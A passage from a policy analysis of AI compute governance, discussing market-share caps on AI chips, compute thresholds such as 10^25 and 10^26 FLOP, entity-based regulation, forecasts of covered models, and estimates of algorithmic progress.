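A 20% cap is stricter than the guidelines on the size of a single company but more lenient on the concentration of the whole market. Five companies with 20% each would obey the cap, but the market's index would be 2,000, which the guidelines class as highly concentrated. To keep the index at or below 1,800 in every case, the cap could be no higher than about 18.7%.

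The two rules can therefore disagree about the same merger. Suppose four companies hold 20% each and two hold 10% each, which gives an index of 1,800. If the two smaller companies merged, the cap would allow it, because the new company would have exactly 20%. But the index would rise by 200 to 2,000, so the agencies would presume harm. A merger between companies with 17% and 5% would break the cap, but in a market of otherwise small companies it would trigger neither presumption.

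These figures appear to remain in force. In February 2025, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson announced that the agency would keep using the guidelines because frequent rewriting is expensive and damages its credibility. Vedder's *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden-Era Merger Guidelines*, a law firm's note, reports that the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division told his staff they would do the same. Vedder found this somewhat surprising, since an all-Democratic commission had adopted the guidelines. The previous version, from 2010, set the threshold for a highly concentrated market at 2,500, so a 20% cap would always have kept the market below it.

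The comparison has limits. The guidelines apply only to mergers, so they don't cover a company that reaches 40% by building its own data centres, and merging companies can try to rebut the presumption. The guidelines also measure shares of a market, meaning a set of products that buyers could substitute for one another. The world's stock of AI chips isn't such a market, because it includes chips that Google and Meta use for their own advertising and never rent out. The 1,800 figure is a guide to what competition authorities consider concentrated, but not to how much concentration of computing power is politically dangerous.

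### Growth without misconduct

A cap would restrict even a company that grew by offering a better service. US antitrust law generally allows such growth and punishes companies for acquiring or protecting a monopoly by unfair means. In a 2004 case that Narechania and Sitaraman discuss, the Supreme Court warned that making companies share their infrastructure "may lessen the incentive for the monopolist, the rival, or both to invest". A cap could discourage investment more directly by preventing the largest company from buying more chips, even if customers were waiting to use them.

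Defenders of a cap can reply that it isn't a punishment. The Hepburn Act applied to every railroad, including those that had never favoured their own cargo, because the conflict of interest was reason enough to regulate them. Similarly, a company with half of the world's computing power could be dangerous under a later owner even if the present one had behaved well.

A company at the cap could also keep growing as long as the others did. If a company has exactly 20% and the rest of the world adds y chips, the company may add up to:

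y × s/(1 − s) = y × 0.2/0.8 = y/4

If the world's stock doubled from 15 million to 30 million H100-equivalents, the company's allowance would double from 3 million to 6 million.

However, the same formula makes one company's growth depend on its rivals' decisions. If they stopped buying chips, it would have to stop too. It could even break the cap without buying anything. Suppose the company has 3 million of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents, and the others retire 1 million old ones. Its share rises from 20% to 21.4%, and it has to sell 200,000 to them or switch off 250,000. A workable rule would need a grace period or some other allowance for changes the company didn't cause.

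Critics of the Merger Guidelines object to relying on market shares at all. *Meet the New FTC—Same as the Old FTC*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, calls the guidelines' approach "anachronistic" and argues that the agencies have abandoned the consumer welfare standard, which tests whether consumers are worse off. A defender of the cap can answer that it is meant to limit political power, which low prices don't reduce. But this makes it harder to borrow numbers from merger policy, which is mainly about competition. The defender would need separate evidence that 20% is safer than 30%, and the literature on AI and concentrated power doesn't yet provide it.

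### Five holders acting together

Five companies can fix prices or agree to exclude a rival, and they can generally coordinate more easily than fifty could. Three companies could together hold a majority of the world's computing power under a 20% cap, but it would take six under a 10% cap.

The cap still makes an abuse of power harder to organise. One company's leaders can decide on a plan in private, whereas three companies have to negotiate, and any of them can refuse or report the others. This matters most for the dangers Davidson and colleagues describe, where one refusal may be enough to expose the plan, and less if the companies have the same interests, as they might in lobbying against regulation.

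The protection also depends on the holders being independent of each other. If all five were in the same country, its government could take control of them. They might also all depend on one supplier. A cap on holdings wouldn't stop Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, from favouring some customers over others. Narechania and Sitaraman's proposal for equal treatment of chip customers would address this, so it could complement a cap.

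A cap might also lead several companies of similar size to race each other and neglect safety. Vipra and West, however, think concentration already pushes cloud companies to release products too early to protect their position. Neither view has decisive evidence. If companies need to cooperate on safety, a cap would increase the number that have to agree, and competition law makes such agreements risky. In 2026, the FTC and the Justice Department opened an inquiry into new guidance on cooperation between competitors, after withdrawing the guidelines they issued in 2000.

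### Control without ownership

A cap on chip ownership would miss nearly all of OpenAI's computing power, because OpenAI rents it. Under a 20% cap, a company could also own 20% of the world's chips and rent another 20%, which would give it twice the intended limit.

Regulators could close this gap by counting each chip towards both its owner and its main user. A developer that owned 5% of the world's chips and rented another 10% would have a total share of 15%. A company that both owned and used a chip would count it only once. If no company's total could exceed 20%, there would still have to be at least five owners and at least five main users, since neither the share a company owns nor the share it mainly uses can exceed its total.

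This count would still miss some forms of control. Vipra and West attribute Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI to OpenAI's need for computing power. Such an investor or supplier may influence a developer's decisions without using the chips itself. A rule could treat two companies as one if either controls the other, but influence is a matter of degree, and companies could arrange their contracts to narrowly avoid meeting the rule's test for control.

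Counting chips by owner would also penalise cloud companies whose customers are mostly small. A company that rents its chips to thousands of start-ups would reach the cap as quickly as one that keeps them all for its own models, although the first does much more to spread access to computing. Regulators could exempt chips rented to anyone at published prices, but they would then have to check how the company treats its customers, which Narechania and Sitaraman consider harder than enforcing a structural rule.

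## The case for thresholds that are updated or tied to the largest model

A fixed threshold is predictable but goes out of date as the industry grows. A share cap keeps pace with the industry, but a company can't be sure it complies unless it knows how many chips everyone else has. Legislators can compromise by setting a threshold that stays the same for a set period, such as a quarter or a year, and then changes. Officials can choose each new threshold, or a formula can tie it to, for example, the largest model trained so far. Legislators can also add a test based on company size, so that less depends on the number of operations.

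### Amendment by officials

Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the European Commission amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold through a delegated act, a regulation that the Commission adopts itself but the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. The Commission is meant to do this when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art, and the Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), a forecast of how many models each threshold will cover, notes that the threshold can be raised or lowered.

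Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. If developers could get the same capability from half as many operations, the threshold would have to fall from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP to cover the same capabilities. More efficient hardware is usually a reason to raise it, since more developers can then afford 10^25 operations, including many that are far from the frontier. When both happen at once, the Commission has to decide whether to keep covering the same capabilities or roughly the same number of developers.

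The Commission had not used this power by July 2025, when its guidelines still applied the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The Digital Omnibus appears to have kept that threshold too.

California's SB 53 gives officials a weaker role. Each year, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's main definitions, including that of "frontier model", and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. The first review is due by 1 January 2027, so the process is still untested.

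Officials can consider evidence that a formula would leave out, such as a model trained with little compute that turns out to be dangerous. But they may also have reason to leave a threshold unchanged, since an official who raises one shortly before an accident is likely to get the blame, while few people will notice if one is raised a year late.

### Frontier-connected thresholds

A frontier-connected threshold is set at a fixed distance below the largest model trained to date, so it moves without a decision by officials. In the version Kumar and Manning describe, a regulator identifies the largest existing model at the start of a three-month period. For those three months, the rule covers every new model that is larger than that one or within the fixed distance below it.

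They measure the distance in orders of magnitude, each of which is a factor of ten. If M is the training compute of the largest model and d is the distance, then:

threshold = M / 10^d

Suppose the largest model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A threshold one order of magnitude lower is 5 × 10^25 FLOP. For a threshold half an order of magnitude lower, the regulator divides by the square root of ten, about 3.16, and gets 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The table also shows what would happen if someone then trained a model four times larger.

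| Distance below the largest model | Threshold if the largest is 5 × 10^26 | Threshold if the largest is 2 × 10^27 |
|---|---|---|
| Half an order of magnitude | 1.6 × 10^26 | 6.3 × 10^26 |
| One order of magnitude | 5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 |
| One and a half orders of magnitude | 1.6 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^25 |

The threshold wouldn't change in the middle of a quarter. If a developer trained the larger model in February, the rule would cover it at once because it exceeds the old record, but the threshold would stay at 5 × 10^25 until April, when it would rise to 2 × 10^26. A developer with a 10^26 FLOP model would therefore have duties in March but not in April. Since training can last several months, the rule would have to specify which date counts, and a developer close to the threshold might delay its model to avoid the duties.

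The main advantage of tying a threshold to the largest model is that the regulator's workload stays steady. Kumar and Manning expect a threshold one order of magnitude below the largest model to cover about 15 new models a year, while the number above any fixed threshold keeps growing.

The main weakness is that the threshold can rise but can't fall, because it is tied to the largest model to date. Suppose again that the largest model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP and that a developer finds a method that needs only a twentieth as many operations. It could match that model with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the frontier-connected threshold. The AI Act's fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would still cover the new model. A regulator could instead use the largest model of the past year, and the threshold would then fall if the whole industry moved to smaller training runs. But this wouldn't help if only one developer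 had the better method and the others continued as before.

A single very large training run could also exempt models that were at the frontier a few months earlier. If a company trained a model with 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would jump from 5 × 10^25 to 10^27, and the developer of a new model as large as the previous record would have no duties. The company with the most computing power would in effect decide how much regulation its rivals faced.

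Another problem is that developers often keep their training compute secret. A regulator would need to know how much compute the largest model used, and if its estimate were off by a factor of two, the threshold would be too. If the threshold were set at a tenth of the largest model's compute, anyone could also multiply it by ten to find out how much the leading developer had used. The regulator could round the figure to hide this, but the threshold would then be less accurate. The regulator would also have to decide whether to count models that a company uses only internally, or models trained in countries that don't share such information.

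Kumar and Manning say the case for a moving threshold depends partly on whether a model's risk comes from its absolute amount of training compute or from the amount relative to the frontier. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it can still do so after a rival trains a model ten times larger. Its ability to break into computer systems may matter less by then, because defenders can use the better model to find and fix their weaknesses. A threshold tied to the frontier is therefore better suited to the risk of cyberattacks than to the risk of biological weapons.

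### The Diffusion rule's threshold for model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule, tied an export control to the best model that anyone could download. The rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, required a licence to export the weights of a model trained with 10^26 or more operations. It exempted open-weight models, whose developers had published the weights.

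A company would usually have been refused a licence, because even one theft could spread a model around the world. But companies based in the United States and 18 other places, including Japan and most of western Europe, could send a model's weights to most countries without a licence if the recipient met security conditions.

The rule also exempted some closed models above 10^26 operations. A closed model escaped control if its developer had used fewer operations than it would take to match the most advanced open-weight model with the most efficient published methods. If N is that number of operations, the threshold was in effect:

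threshold = 10^26 or N, whichever is larger

When the rule appeared, no known open-weight model had used more than 10^26 operations, so the threshold was 10^26. Suppose a developer later published a model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be exempt, while one trained with 4 × 10^26 would still need a licence. If someone published a stronger model that took 8 × 10^26 operations to match, both closed models would be exempt.

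The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that nobody would steal a closed model if a better one was free. It also expected foreign developers to keep releasing models just behind the frontier, which would make controls on comparable American models ineffective. An open-weight developer in any country, including China, could therefore have raised the American threshold by publishing a stronger model.

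To give exporters certainty, the rule provided that N "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". Otherwise, N would fall over time as better methods reduced the number of operations needed to match a given model. In the example, if a new method could match the first open-weight model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would still be 3 × 10^26.

This could have exempted closed models that were more capable than any open one. The rule calculated N from published methods, but the Bureau of Industry and Security observed that closed developers had secret methods that got more from the same compute. A developer using such methods might have spent 2 × 10^26 operations on a model better than the open-weight model that set N at 3 × 10^26, and its model would have been exempt under the wording of the control. The rule's preamble instead says the exemption covers closed models that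 are "less powerful" than the best open one, and the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reads it the same way in *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Comparing capability directly would have kept the better model subject to the control.

Exporters would have needed help to apply the exemption, which they could get from published guidance, technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or an official classification. The formula still required official judgement, because someone would have had to choose the benchmarks for comparing models and estimate how much compute the best published methods would need.

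The rule was also unusually specific about artificial training data. If data generated by another model accounted for more than 10% of the training, measured in operations, the developer had to count the operations that produced the data, plus those used to train the other model if its weights were unpublished. Published data was exempt. In the earlier example of a model with 8 billion parameters, a larger model wrote one trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens. That is less than 7% of the data, so the rule would count only the main training run, or 7.2 × 10^23 operations. If the larger model was unpublished and wrote two trillion tokens, or 13%, the total would be about 3.8 × 10^25.

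Companies could also fine-tune an open-weight model up to a limit without losing its exemption. The preamble sets this limit at 2 × 10^25 additional operations, while the text of the control sets it at 2.5 × 10^25. Both allow more for very large models.

The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before most of its requirements took effect. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists it as defunct. The rule also limited what share of its computing power an approved company could place abroad.

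### Whether updating is enough

An updated threshold is still based on training compute, which critics argue is the wrong thing to measure. Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made this argument in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* in July 2024. She considered the relationship between compute and risk highly uncertain and fast-changing. Small models were overtaking much larger ones from a year or two earlier, and developers could improve a model considerably after its main training run. Cohere's lab made the same case to policymakers in a shorter paper that year.

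Besides criticising thresholds, Hooker suggested one that adjusts automatically to the models released each year, and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk. A threshold based on a model's rank would avoid one problem with tying the threshold to the largest model, because the size of that model would not affect how many were covered. If developers released 200 models in a year and the rule covered the top 5%, it would cover ten. But a regulator would need a nearly complete list of models to calculate the percentage, and someone could raise the number covered by releasing many small ones.

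OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, shortly after these criticisms. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, treats o1 as evidence that training compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. Many had expected OpenAI's next leading model to use far more training compute than GPT-4. Instead, o1 improved on other models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, and through extra computation while answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP yet beat many leading models at mathematics and programming.

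Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that regular updates can make a compute threshold workable. A regulator could lower the threshold to include models like o1-mini, but it would then also include many ordinary models. The regulator would also have to keep revising the definition of training compute. It would have to decide whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point. If a model keeps learning from its users after release, the regulator would have to decide whether its daily operation counts as training. And if one model invents a more efficient design for the next, the regulator would have to decide whether any of the first model's compute counts toward the second. They think regulators could answer such questions, but that states would answer them differently and developers would exploit the differences.

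Supporters of these thresholds also see problems with the obvious alternative, regulating models that show dangerous abilities. Researchers disagree about how to measure some of these abilities, and the abilities may emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. If a developer's legal duties began when it discovered a dangerous ability, it would also have a reason not to look for one.

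This criticism is strongest against rules that rely on compute alone, and weaker against a threshold used only as a first filter. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that nobody has found a measurable property of a model that works better than training compute. They conclude that the law should focus on the developer instead.

### Regulating the company

Under entity-based regulation, a company's characteristics determine whether it has special duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that covers a developer if it spent more than $1 billion on research and development for general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They present the figure as an illustration and say that legislators could instead count only spending on compute.

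The duties would then apply to the company's activities as a whole, including some that have little to do with any one model. A foreign government might steal a company's training methods, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. A company might also run hundreds of small models together, none of which reaches a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which US law often regulates as institutions because a failure in their procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drugs are different, since what a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes that pill more dangerous.

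This approach also makes it less important to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly modify and combine their models, so a law that requires a report on each new one has to specify how large a change makes a model new. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in any of its models, and report separately when it makes a decision that could greatly increase the risk.

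One objection is that a company could split its spending among several subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as the tests for common control in banking law. With so few companies at the frontier, evasion would also be easy to notice.

They are less confident about smaller developers. If dangerous abilities become cheap to develop, a company that spends far less than $1 billion could produce a model that helps someone build a weapon, and they admit they have no very good answer. This gap might already be significant. At about $125 million per 10^26 operations, $1 billion would buy 8 × 10^26, so a company that spends modestly on staff and experiments could train a model with several times the compute of the American threshold without reaching the spending test.

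Legislators could avoid this by covering any company that meets either test, so that one model above 10^26 FLOP would be enough. Requiring both tests would cover fewer companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard such combinations as a sensible intermediate step, but they expect a spending test to need fewer updates than a compute threshold because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. The spending test would still need some updates, since $1 billion is also a fixed number.

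State laws already combine the two approaches. SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York amended its RAISE Act to use a similar revenue test. Revenue is easier to check than research spending because companies already report it for other purposes. But a well-funded start-up can train a very large model before it has anything to sell, and it would have only the lighter duties in California.

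Adding a cost test can make a fixed compute threshold rise automatically. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that California's legislators added SB 1047's second condition, a training cost of more than $100 million, because critics expected cheaper computing to bring ordinary models above 10^26 operations. At the price above, $100 million buys 8 × 10^25 operations, so every model over the compute threshold would also have passed the cost test. If the price halved, $100 million would buy 1.6 × 10^26 operations, which would become the effective threshold. Like the frontier-connected threshold, it would rise as computing got cheaper, even if better algorithms were making smaller training runs more dangerous.

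### A share cap converted into a number of chips

Regulators could make a share cap more predictable by converting it into a fixed number of chips once a year. They already do something similar in other fields, such as when US agencies adjust the size of merger that companies must report. Each January, the regulator would publish its estimate of the world's compute stock and multiply it by the percentage in the law. With a 20% cap and a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, the limit would be:

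0.2 × 20 million = 4 million H100-equivalents

Every company would then know its limit for the year and could plan its purchases without tracking its rivals. It wouldn't end up breaking the law just because another company had retired old chips. If the world's stock grew to 30 million by the following January, the limit would rise to 6 million.

The limit would become stricter during the year as the rest of the world bought chips. A company that stayed at 4 million while the stock grew from 20 million to 30 million would see its share fall from 20% to 13.3%. In general, if the stock grows by a fraction g, a company at the limit ends the year with:

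final share = s / (1 + g)

If the stock doubled, a company at a 20% cap would end the year with 10%. It might then buy many chips as soon as the new limit took effect, driving up prices for everyone else. Quarterly updates would reduce this problem but give companies less time to plan.

Alternatively, the regulator could base the limit on its forecast for the middle of the year. If it expected 25 million chips by then, the limit would be 5 million. But in January, when there were only 20 million chips, a company could hold 25% of the world's stock. As few as four companies could then hold all of it, instead of the minimum of five that a 20% cap guarantees.

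The regulator's estimate could also be wrong. If it were 20 million chips but the true stock were 18 million, a company with 4 million would have 22.2% of the stock, not 20%. The law would have to treat the published figure as final for the year, or companies would again have to guess whether they complied. The regulator could correct the error in the next year's figure and give extra time to any company that had to sell chips as a result.

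## How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

A fixed FLOP threshold can go out of date in opposite ways. As budgets grow and chips get cheaper, more models cross it, including ordinary ones. Better methods also let developers build models as capable as those lawmakers meant to cover while staying below it. A count of training operations also misses much of the work that developers move out of training, such as when a model computes for longer before it answers or learns from a larger model's output.

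### How many models pass the thresholds

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed fixed compute thresholds through 2028. Using 2017 to 2023 figures from Epoch AI's dataset of notable models, they built scenarios for how each year's new models would be distributed by training compute, then counted the models above each threshold in every scenario. Their 90% intervals for the end of 2028 are 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26. When they wrote, the totals were about 30 and 2.

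The number of models above a fixed threshold is forecast to grow by more each year, while the median forecast for models within one order of magnitude of the largest stays at 14 to 16 a year. The count above the American threshold is forecast to rise from 2 to between 45 and 148 in under four years, an average of 12 to 40 new models a year. At the low end, that threshold would cover no more new models a year than one that followed the frontier, so the workload would be no greater.

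The count of models above the European threshold could also reach the low end of its projected range without developers releasing them any faster. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, roughly two new models a month exceeded 10^25 FLOP in 2024. At that rate, Epoch AI's count would rise from 33 in mid-2025 to about 117 by the end of 2028. Reaching the high end of 306 would take 78 new models a year.

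Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method a month later. It projects the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of training, then assumes that the sizes of other models relative to the largest will be distributed as they were from 2010 to 2024. Its median forecast is about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, 80 by the start of 2028 and 235 by the start of 2030. Growth at a constant rate between the last two figures would give about 137 at the end of 2028, near the top of Kumar and Manning's range.

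| | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning's count, April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| Epoch AI's count, models up to about mid-2025 | 33, and 22 more that it can't rule out | 2 |
| Epoch AI's forecast, start of 2027 | | 30 (10 to 80 across scenarios) |
| Kumar and Manning's forecast, end of 2028 | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI's forecast, 2030 | | 235 (61 to 528 across scenarios) |

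Both forecasts probably undercount because they include only notable models. A model counts as notable if, for example, it sets a record, is widely used or is highly cited, and most models well behind the frontier do none of these things. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP but considered only 156 of them notable. The same gap will open at 10^25 and 10^26 as those thresholds fall behind the frontier. The forecasts also assume that developers will keep spreading compute across large and small models much as they did in the past. Epoch AI found that using the pattern of one unusual year instead of another could change its results by up to a factor of two.

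Nobody outside the industry can check the forecasts properly, because the public count is well out of date and based on rough estimates. Epoch AI's list contains no model released after about mid-2025, and there appear to be no public compute estimates for the leading closed models of 2026. The two models on the list above 10^26 FLOP are xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. The Claude Opus 4 figure is speculative, and Epoch AI thinks the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10^25.

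Only nine of the 33 entries have what Epoch AI calls high-precision estimates, and eight have no figure. For many of the others, Epoch AI estimated training compute from benchmark scores (results on standard tests). When it tried this on models with known training compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. This method puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but if that is too low by a factor of 2.2, the true figure is 1.4 × 10^26, which is over the American threshold. The European Commission receives providers' own estimates, so it should know more than the public about how many models the AI Act covers.

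### Bigger budgets and cheaper chips

At 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes 69.4 million H100-hours. These cost about $139 million if an H100 rents for $2 an hour.

Epoch AI projects that the computing speed a dollar buys will grow by about 1.3 times a year. The leading chips get about 1.4 times faster each year, but their prices also rise somewhat. If rents follow, 10^26 operations will cost the following after three years:

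$139 million / 1.3³ = $139 million / 2.2 = $63 million

An earlier estimate of 1.4 times a year gives $51 million. Rental prices can depart from this trend for a while when chips are scarce. Even so, cheaper chips alone would make the threshold out of date fairly slowly. At 1.3 times a year, it would take almost nine years for 10^26 operations to cost what 10^25 cost at the start.

Company budgets matter much more. Investment in the hardware for the largest training run has grown about threefold a year, and the runs themselves are getting about 13% longer each year in Epoch AI's projection. Together these give:

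3 × 1.3 × 1.13 = 4.4

This is close to the 4.6-fold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI's median forecast assumes. Rising spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth, measured in orders of magnitude. At 4.6 times a year, a threshold set at the training compute of today's largest model would be about a tenth of the largest model's compute 18 months later. Grok-3, released in February 2025, used about 22 times as much training compute as GPT-4, released less than two years earlier.

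The number of models above a threshold depends mainly on whether investors keep paying for larger training runs. In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, the largest cluster of chips costs no more than $30 billion in 2030, compared with $200 billion in its median scenario, and only about three models a year come near the frontier. The number of models above 10^26 FLOP still reaches 61 by 2030, because even with this lower spending, developers would be training models well above that size.

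### The same capability from fewer operations

Algorithmic progress works against the threshold from the other side. Suppose that developers need g times less training compute each year to reach a given capability. After t years, a model trained with F operations can do what once took:

F × g^t

An earlier paper by Ho and others, which covers 2012 to 2023, found that g was about 3 for pre-training, the main training run. At that rate, after three years 10^25 FLOP would achieve what took 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. A developer could then stay at the European threshold and match an earlier model that had used more than twice the American threshold.

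Newer estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give a central figure of about 6. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives 16 or 60, depending on the averaging method. Epoch AI's newsletter post *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

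| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Source | What 10^25 FLOP matches after three years | Time for a capability to get from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Earlier paper by Ho and others | 2.7 × 10^26 | 25 months |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.2 × 10^27 | 15 months |
| 10 times | Epoch AI, best guess | 10^28 | 12 months |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 4.1 × 10^28 | 10 months |
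| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 2.2 × 10^30 | 7 months |

The bottom rows of the third column shouldn't be taken literally. Nobody has trained a model with close to 10^30 FLOP, so nobody knows what such a model could do. The last column is a better guide for a regulator because it starts from a capability that already exists.

A real example shows the size of the effect. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which took an estimated 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP and scored 49.9 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. Seven months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The weaker model was over three times the European threshold, and the stronger one was at 38% of it. (Both compute figures are rough, and a model can be better at benchmarks than at practical work.)

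### Why the estimates differ so much

Ho and colleagues began by putting 179 models on one scale of capability. Any single benchmark is useful only for a few years, because early models all fail it and later ones all pass. They therefore combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, using the models that had taken several of them to work out how hard each benchmark was. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute in this way:

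capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with more compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year and k stays the same, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

To measure k separately from b, they needed groups of models that differ in size but share the same methods and data. They had enough information for only three such groups, all of them generations of Meta's Llama, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives:

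exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, a small error in it changes the result a lot. The Llama 2 models alone give a k of 0.20 and a yearly factor of 4, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and a factor of 20. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but couldn't find a reason to drop it. Across the three groups, the plausible yearly factor ranges from 1 (no progress) to 50.

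MIRI's method is simpler. For each level of the Artificial Analysis index, it finds the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, then fits a line through them to measure how steeply the compute falls over time. The median line falls by a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average of all the lines falls by a factor of almost 60. The post's forecast, which also draws on other evidence, is a factor of about 20 over the next year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

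The two analyses also measure different things. MIRI looked at catch-up, meaning how quickly others can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. Unlike the leader, followers know that the capability is possible and can train on the leading model's output. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew developers had trained this way, to isolate the effect of a model's own training run.

The catch-up rate is more relevant to a threshold, because a regulator who sees a dangerous ability appear in a very large model wants to know when developers will be able to reproduce it, using any method, with less compute than the threshold.

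However, MIRI's figures are the less reliable of the two. Some levels of the index have only a few models to fit a line to, and the yearly factors for single levels range from 2 to almost 30,000. The highest factor comes from a line that starts with Grok-3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with less than a tenth of the compute, but *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* acknowledges that this was because Anthropic was more efficient than xAI, not because algorithms improved that much in a week. When the author reran the analysis without Grok-3 and Llama 3.1, the average fell to 44 while the median stayed at 16, which is a reason to prefer the median.

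Errors in the compute estimates also bias the result. The method picks the most efficient model at each level, so a model with underestimated compute is likely to set the trend. MIRI used estimates that Epoch AI's database rates as accurate to within a factor of 3 or 10, and left out those rated as accurate only to within a factor of 30. Early versions of the analysis gave a factor of 200 a year because of a few wrong entries. Developers may also have trained recent models to do well on the benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is.

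At the other end, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, collects three estimates between about 3 and 4. Their agreement is less reassuring than it looks because one is based on training compute, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one comes from the falling price of running models.

The estimated rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which capability is measured. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an older study of image recognition, points out that better algorithms seem to contribute little when the test is easy, since early models could have passed it with somewhat more compute. But they seem to explain almost all the progress on a hard test, since early models might have needed an impossible amount of compute to pass. A regulator therefore can't rely on a single rate to judge how fast the compute needed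 for a particular capability, such as helping with bioweapons, is falling.

Researchers disagree about what drives the progress. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, much of it probably comes from better training data. The newsletter also discusses evidence that some improvements save more computation in larger models. In one experiment, the transformer design behind today's language models was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds for much larger models, most of developers' efficiency gains could have come from using a few old inventions at larger scale.

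These disagreements affect when a threshold fails more than whether it fails. Even if the compute needed only halves each year, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP now will take 10^25 after three years and four months. A threshold meant to last a decade would fail on every estimate above except the very lowest end of Ho and colleagues' range.

### Work outside the training run

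Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. It attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training, the stages after the main training run, which were then giving larger gains than the main run for the same compute. Until then, each new generation of OpenAI's main models had used far more training compute than the last.

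GPT-5 was nonetheless much more capable. Ho and colleagues score GPT-5 at 2.65 on their scale, with its reasoning set to high, and GPT-4.5 at 2.09. The gap is about as large as a typical year's progress at the frontier. With their average k, producing it through training compute alone would have taken:

exp(0.56/0.168) ≈ 28 times as much compute

A rule that ranked the two models by training compute would have put them in the wrong order. The break in the trend may have been temporary, since Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next generation to use more training compute again.

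Part of GPT-5's advantage comes from the computation it does while answering. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show more clearly how this computation can replace some of the computation used in training. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which reasons before it answers, beats Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven months earlier, although its training took roughly a tenth of the compute. But *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* notes that the newer model costs more to use, because it writes so many more tokens for each answer.

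How much this weakens a threshold depends on whether the extra cost would deter someone dangerous. The same post argues that it usually wouldn't, citing research in which a language model produced working software exploits for about $24 each. A criminal who can get an exploit for $24 won't be put off if longer reasoning raises the price to $100. A commenter replied that costs still matter for the hardest tasks models can do, where a single attempt may take a lot of computation. Either way, the user does this computation, often long after the developer has finished counting FLOPs toward the threshold.

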